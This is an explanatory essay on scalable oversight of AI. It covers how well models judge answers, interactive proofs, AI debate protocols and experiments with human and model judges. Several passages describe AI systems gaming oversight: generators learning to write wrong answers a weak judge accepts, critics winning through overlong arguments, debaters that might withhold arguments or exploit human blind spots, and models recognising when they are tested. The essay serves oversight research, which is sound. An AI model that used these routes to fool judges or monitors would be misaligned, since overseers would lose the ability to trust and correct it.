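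*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers. Three models answered 905 trivia questions, then judged other models' answers without seeing the official answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts were correct 80% of the time on average. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 79% and 62%. Only PaLM-2 seemed better at judging, with 66% of its answers and 70% of its verdicts correct.

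The ranking changes if each judge is compared with a verifier that always gives the same verdict. For each set of answers, the top row below shows the accuracy of either "always right" or "always wrong", whichever is higher, and the other rows show each judge's accuracy.

| Judge | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's answers | PaLM-2's answers | Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time | 79% | 88% | 66% | 54% |
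| GPT-3.5 | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |

The comparison is approximate because Oh and colleagues left out some answers on which a judge gave no clear verdict. Even so, PaLM-2 never did better than a judge that always gives the same verdict, although it was the only model that seemed to judge better than it answered. GPT-4 did better than such a judge on all three sets, although it seemed to judge worse than it answered. GPT-3.5 scored 33% on the answers of Vicuna, a small open model, which is worse than a coin toss. Vicuna often added new questions after its answer, and the judges treated such responses inconsistently.

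Base rates don't explain everything, though. In the published counts for questions that each judge had itself answered correctly, GPT-4 accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers, GPT-3.5 68% and PaLM-2 84%. A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to use it when judging another model's answer.

Training can improve either ability while doing little for the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to solve problems improves its judging very little and sometimes makes it worse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned to tell correct round trips through a network from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct one, which requires knowing which road to take next as well as how to check a finished trip.

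### Deceptive answers and unfinished ones

Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments were unintentional mistakes. Saunders and colleagues, however, asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to notice, then had others look for flaws. The readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a list of criticisms written by a model. The passages took at most about ten minutes to read, and the writers were not experts in deception. *Tampered ML* also used planted flaws, but nobody had refined them to evade the verifiers. Verifiers catch strong models' ordinary mistakes at low rates, and the rates would probably be even lower if a strong model were trying to hide its mistakes.

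The choice of problems also limits the conclusions. Researchers need known answers to score the verdicts, so they mostly use mathematics, trivia and code with tests. Davidson and colleagues also noticed that recent models sometimes recognised they were being tested, and such models may judge differently in normal use. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Hardly any of the experiments test whether a verifier can tell if an unfinished answer can still become correct. That ability would turn the verifier into a generator. An overseer could measure it by cutting a model's answers off halfway and having the model complete each beginning 64 times. If any completion is correct, a verifier that rejected the beginning was wrong. It is harder to tell whether a verifier was wrong to accept a beginning, because all 64 completions can fail even when a correct one is possible.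 If the model completes a beginning correctly 5% of the time, all 64 attempts will still fail in about one case in 27. If it almost never completes the beginning correctly, the test will usually misclassify a hard but promising beginning as hopeless.

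## How critique and debate extend what a verifier can check

The verifiers in those measurements judged each answer from its text alone. A verifier that can also ask questions or consider an opponent's objections can check claims that it could not check just by reading the answer.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and that it has no reason to trust. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim at least two-thirds of the time, and no prover, however powerful, may convince it of a false claim more than a third of the time. Repeating the conversation enough times and taking the majority verdict makes both error rates arbitrarily small.

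Bellare and Goldwasser describe a small protocol for proving that a number is not a square modulo N. Suppose the prover claims that 2 is not a square modulo 77. The verifier secretly picks a random number that shares no factor with 77, such as 10, and squares it, which gives 23 modulo 77. It then tosses a coin and sends the prover 23 if it lands heads or 2 × 23 = 46 if it lands tails. The prover has to say how the coin landed.

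A prover that can recognise squares can easily tell how the coin landed, because 23 is a square modulo 77 and 46 is not. If the claim were false, both messages would be squares, and the verifier would be equally likely to send any given square after heads as after tails. Even an all-powerful prover could then only guess, and its chance of guessing 20 tosses in a row correctly would be about one in a million.

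At the end, the verifier is convinced but no better at recognising squares, because the prover has told it only the result of the verifier's own coin flip.

Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes classical planning and is probably much larger than NP. A powerful enough prover could therefore convince the school's clerk that no clash-free timetable exists, although nobody knows of a short written proof that would work in every such case. The prover could also settle whether a half-filled timetable can still be completed, and the clerk could use those answers to build a full one. But the clerk could do this only while the prover was answering, so interaction greatly extends what they can check without changing what they can produce alone.

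The theory assumes that the verifier carries out its checks correctly, but people may make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a false claim survives each round of questions 60% of the time, it will survive ten rounds only 0.6% of the time. As with votes among several verifiers, this holds only if the errors in different rounds are independent.

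### What the prover has to be able to do

In the coin-toss protocol, the prover only needs to recognise squares. For the opposite claim, that a number is a square, every general interactive proof Bellare and Goldwasser knew of required the prover to factor N.

They did find one for when N is known to be the product of a fixed number of different odd primes. Modulo 77, for example, there are three types of non-square, represented by 2, 3 and 6, and the product of two non-squares is a square only if they are of the same type. To prove that 15 is a square, the prover multiplies it by each of these numbers, which gives 30, 45 and 13, and uses the coin-toss protocol to show that none of the results is a square. If 15 were a non-square, it would share a type with 2, 3 or 6, and one of the products would be a square. The prover also has to show that 2, 3 and 6 are non-squares of different types,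 which it can do in the same way. The number of types roughly doubles with each extra prime, so the method soon becomes impractical.

There may be problems in NP whose answers a prover cannot prove, even if it can instantly decide every instance and has polynomial time for everything else. The proof that such problems exist needs a slightly stronger assumption than Bellare and Goldwasser's result about search and decision, because it also has to rule out methods that make random choices.

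The problem is again padded, and the proof resembles the earlier one. If a suitable prover existed, a programmer could do without the decider by trying every combination of the decider's possible answers. This time, the programmer simulates both sides of the conversation instead of checking a witness. A false claim would almost never pass, because no prover can reliably convince the verifier of something false.

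This problem is contrived, but proving can also take a lot of computation for natural problems. The best method that Bellare and Goldwasser cite for proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment requires a prover that can count solutions, which is thought to be much harder than finding one. An AI system may therefore be able to determine that an answer is right without being able to prove it.

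### Two provers in competition

Interactive proofs work for claims with exact mathematical definitions. Some claims lack one. For example, whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which the verifier can consult but nobody can write down as a formula. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out that the PSPACE theorem fails for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. They also point out that a verifier can still check these computations efficiently if two provers compete.

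In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose the systems disagree about the result of a million-step computation. One debater states the state of the computation at the halfway point. The other says which half contains a mistake, and they divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If both sides play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate they must inspect, and concludes that very few are needed even for complex problems.

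*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces through the function, and the critic disputes what one library call does. The programmer cites the documentation, and the critic replies that a different version of the library is installed. The judge can settle the whole dispute by looking up the version number.

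The 2018 proof puts no limit on either debater's computing power, so the honest side might have to search through every possible solution to win. In doubly-efficient debate, if solving the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T × log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. In the simplest version, one debater writes out its whole argument, the other points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

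Another version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that 75% of people would call one study flawed. If its opponent objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. This requires few human judgments only when small errors in the predictions have little effect on the conclusion. Such errors hardly change the average of 1,000 people's answers, for example, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even.

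The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that someone has to write out the full argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters who expand only the disputed part of an argument avoid this problem, but a dishonest one can then exploit the difference between knowing that a flaw exists and finding it. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly show that the number is composite, so it knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. If it guesses, it will probably choose a range without a factor, and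 each further division lowers its chance of reaching one.

People can usually confirm a flaw in an argument once someone points it out. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, an honest critic knows the argument has a flaw but can't point to it. The problem also arose without prompting in experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the critic, now called the estimator, only assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. The prover gains by finding errors in the estimator's probabilities.

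Suppose exactly one of an argument's ten claims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the argument as a whole. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, and if it is, the estimate is only ten points too low, so the prover gains very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with any dishonest prover if it has a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. But that multiple grows very quickly with the number of claims in each division. For q claims, the bound includes the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 1,536 for three claims and about 11 billion for ten.

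An honest prover can win against any estimator only if it can answer every smaller claim itself and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the conclusion that most studies support it still holds when a few are flawed. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and it could be any of them, each step is 99% likely to be right, yet the conclusion never follows. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects correct answers along with incorrect ones. Stability is also hard to define. The first version of the paper defined it in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

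AISI lists many of these conditions as open problems:

- The honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to pursue. Can a protocol demand less accuracy?
- The proof that a good estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable but has no proof.
- The estimator never gives counterarguments. Can a protocol bring them back, along with cross-examination, without also bringing back obfuscation?
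- Most real arguments contain at least one step on which everything depends. Can extra evidence make them stable, and how can anyone tell whether several pieces of evidence are really independent?
- The theorems guarantee nothing about questions that have no perfect answer. Could a protocol at least ensure that the system gives its honest best guess?

A debater might also withhold its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Another problem is that people may be wrong about whole categories of question, and a debater could steer the debate towards those. In the online discussion of UK AISI's research agenda, a member of the team suggested assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would then report uncertainty whenever errors on that share of questions could reverse the result.

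### Experiments with human judges

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't, and those who sent none did best. Many of them may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model alone, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

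Recchia and colleagues' own experiments found no benefit from human checking. In the first, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who consulted it. Showing people arguments for both answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the second, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and an invented language, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look into. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have made them right 75% of the time.

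The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which advisers argued for an assigned answer. Judges agreed more often with the stronger advisers and were therefore less accurate.

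Debate gives people reasons to doubt both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific topics before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. When there was only one adviser, it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What people read | Right before | Right after |
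|---|---|---|
| One adviser's case | 51% | 49% |
| A debate | 41% | 58% |
| A debate, with groups deciding by majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The debate readers started below 50%, so some of their gain could have come from guessing again. Combining them with the people who read a debate before a group discussion gives stronger evidence. In this larger sample, 61% chose the right answer after the debate, as did 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. The group discussion afterwards didn't help.

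*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2% for people who already held mainstream beliefs, but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

An adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. A harder test would be to compare an oversight method with an adviser that chooses its own answer, as ordinary AI systems do. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model used this way.

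### Experiments with model judges

Training can require far more verdicts than people could give, so developers often use a weaker model as the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could have been chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Discussion between copies of one model could also favour the wrong side. In panels of three copies, judges in a correct minority changed their minds 26% of the time, compared with 18% for judges in a mistaken minority. In more varied panels, judges in a mistaken minority changed their minds more often than those in a correct one. In the COVID-19 study, however, model judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

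In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer and argued for it, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or objected, and the weaker model judged the answer. In three pairs, adding the critic lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more right answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

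The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, so longer exchanges may not be worthwhile.

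A judge can also reject a wrong answer because of a mistaken objection, and training will then reward the critic for the mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that most experiments score only the verdict. It provides five datasets, most with errors that experts have identified, so that researchers can check whether a judge or critic found the real flaw.

A critic may help most during training, when the generator is learning to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the generator learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with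 an exact answer checker reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the slightly higher peak, because an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. The generator learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the generator reply to the critique made up for this.

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn such tricks unless developers restrict them. An overseer who trains a critic therefore needs to recheck samples of both the critic's successful objections and the generator's accepted answers.
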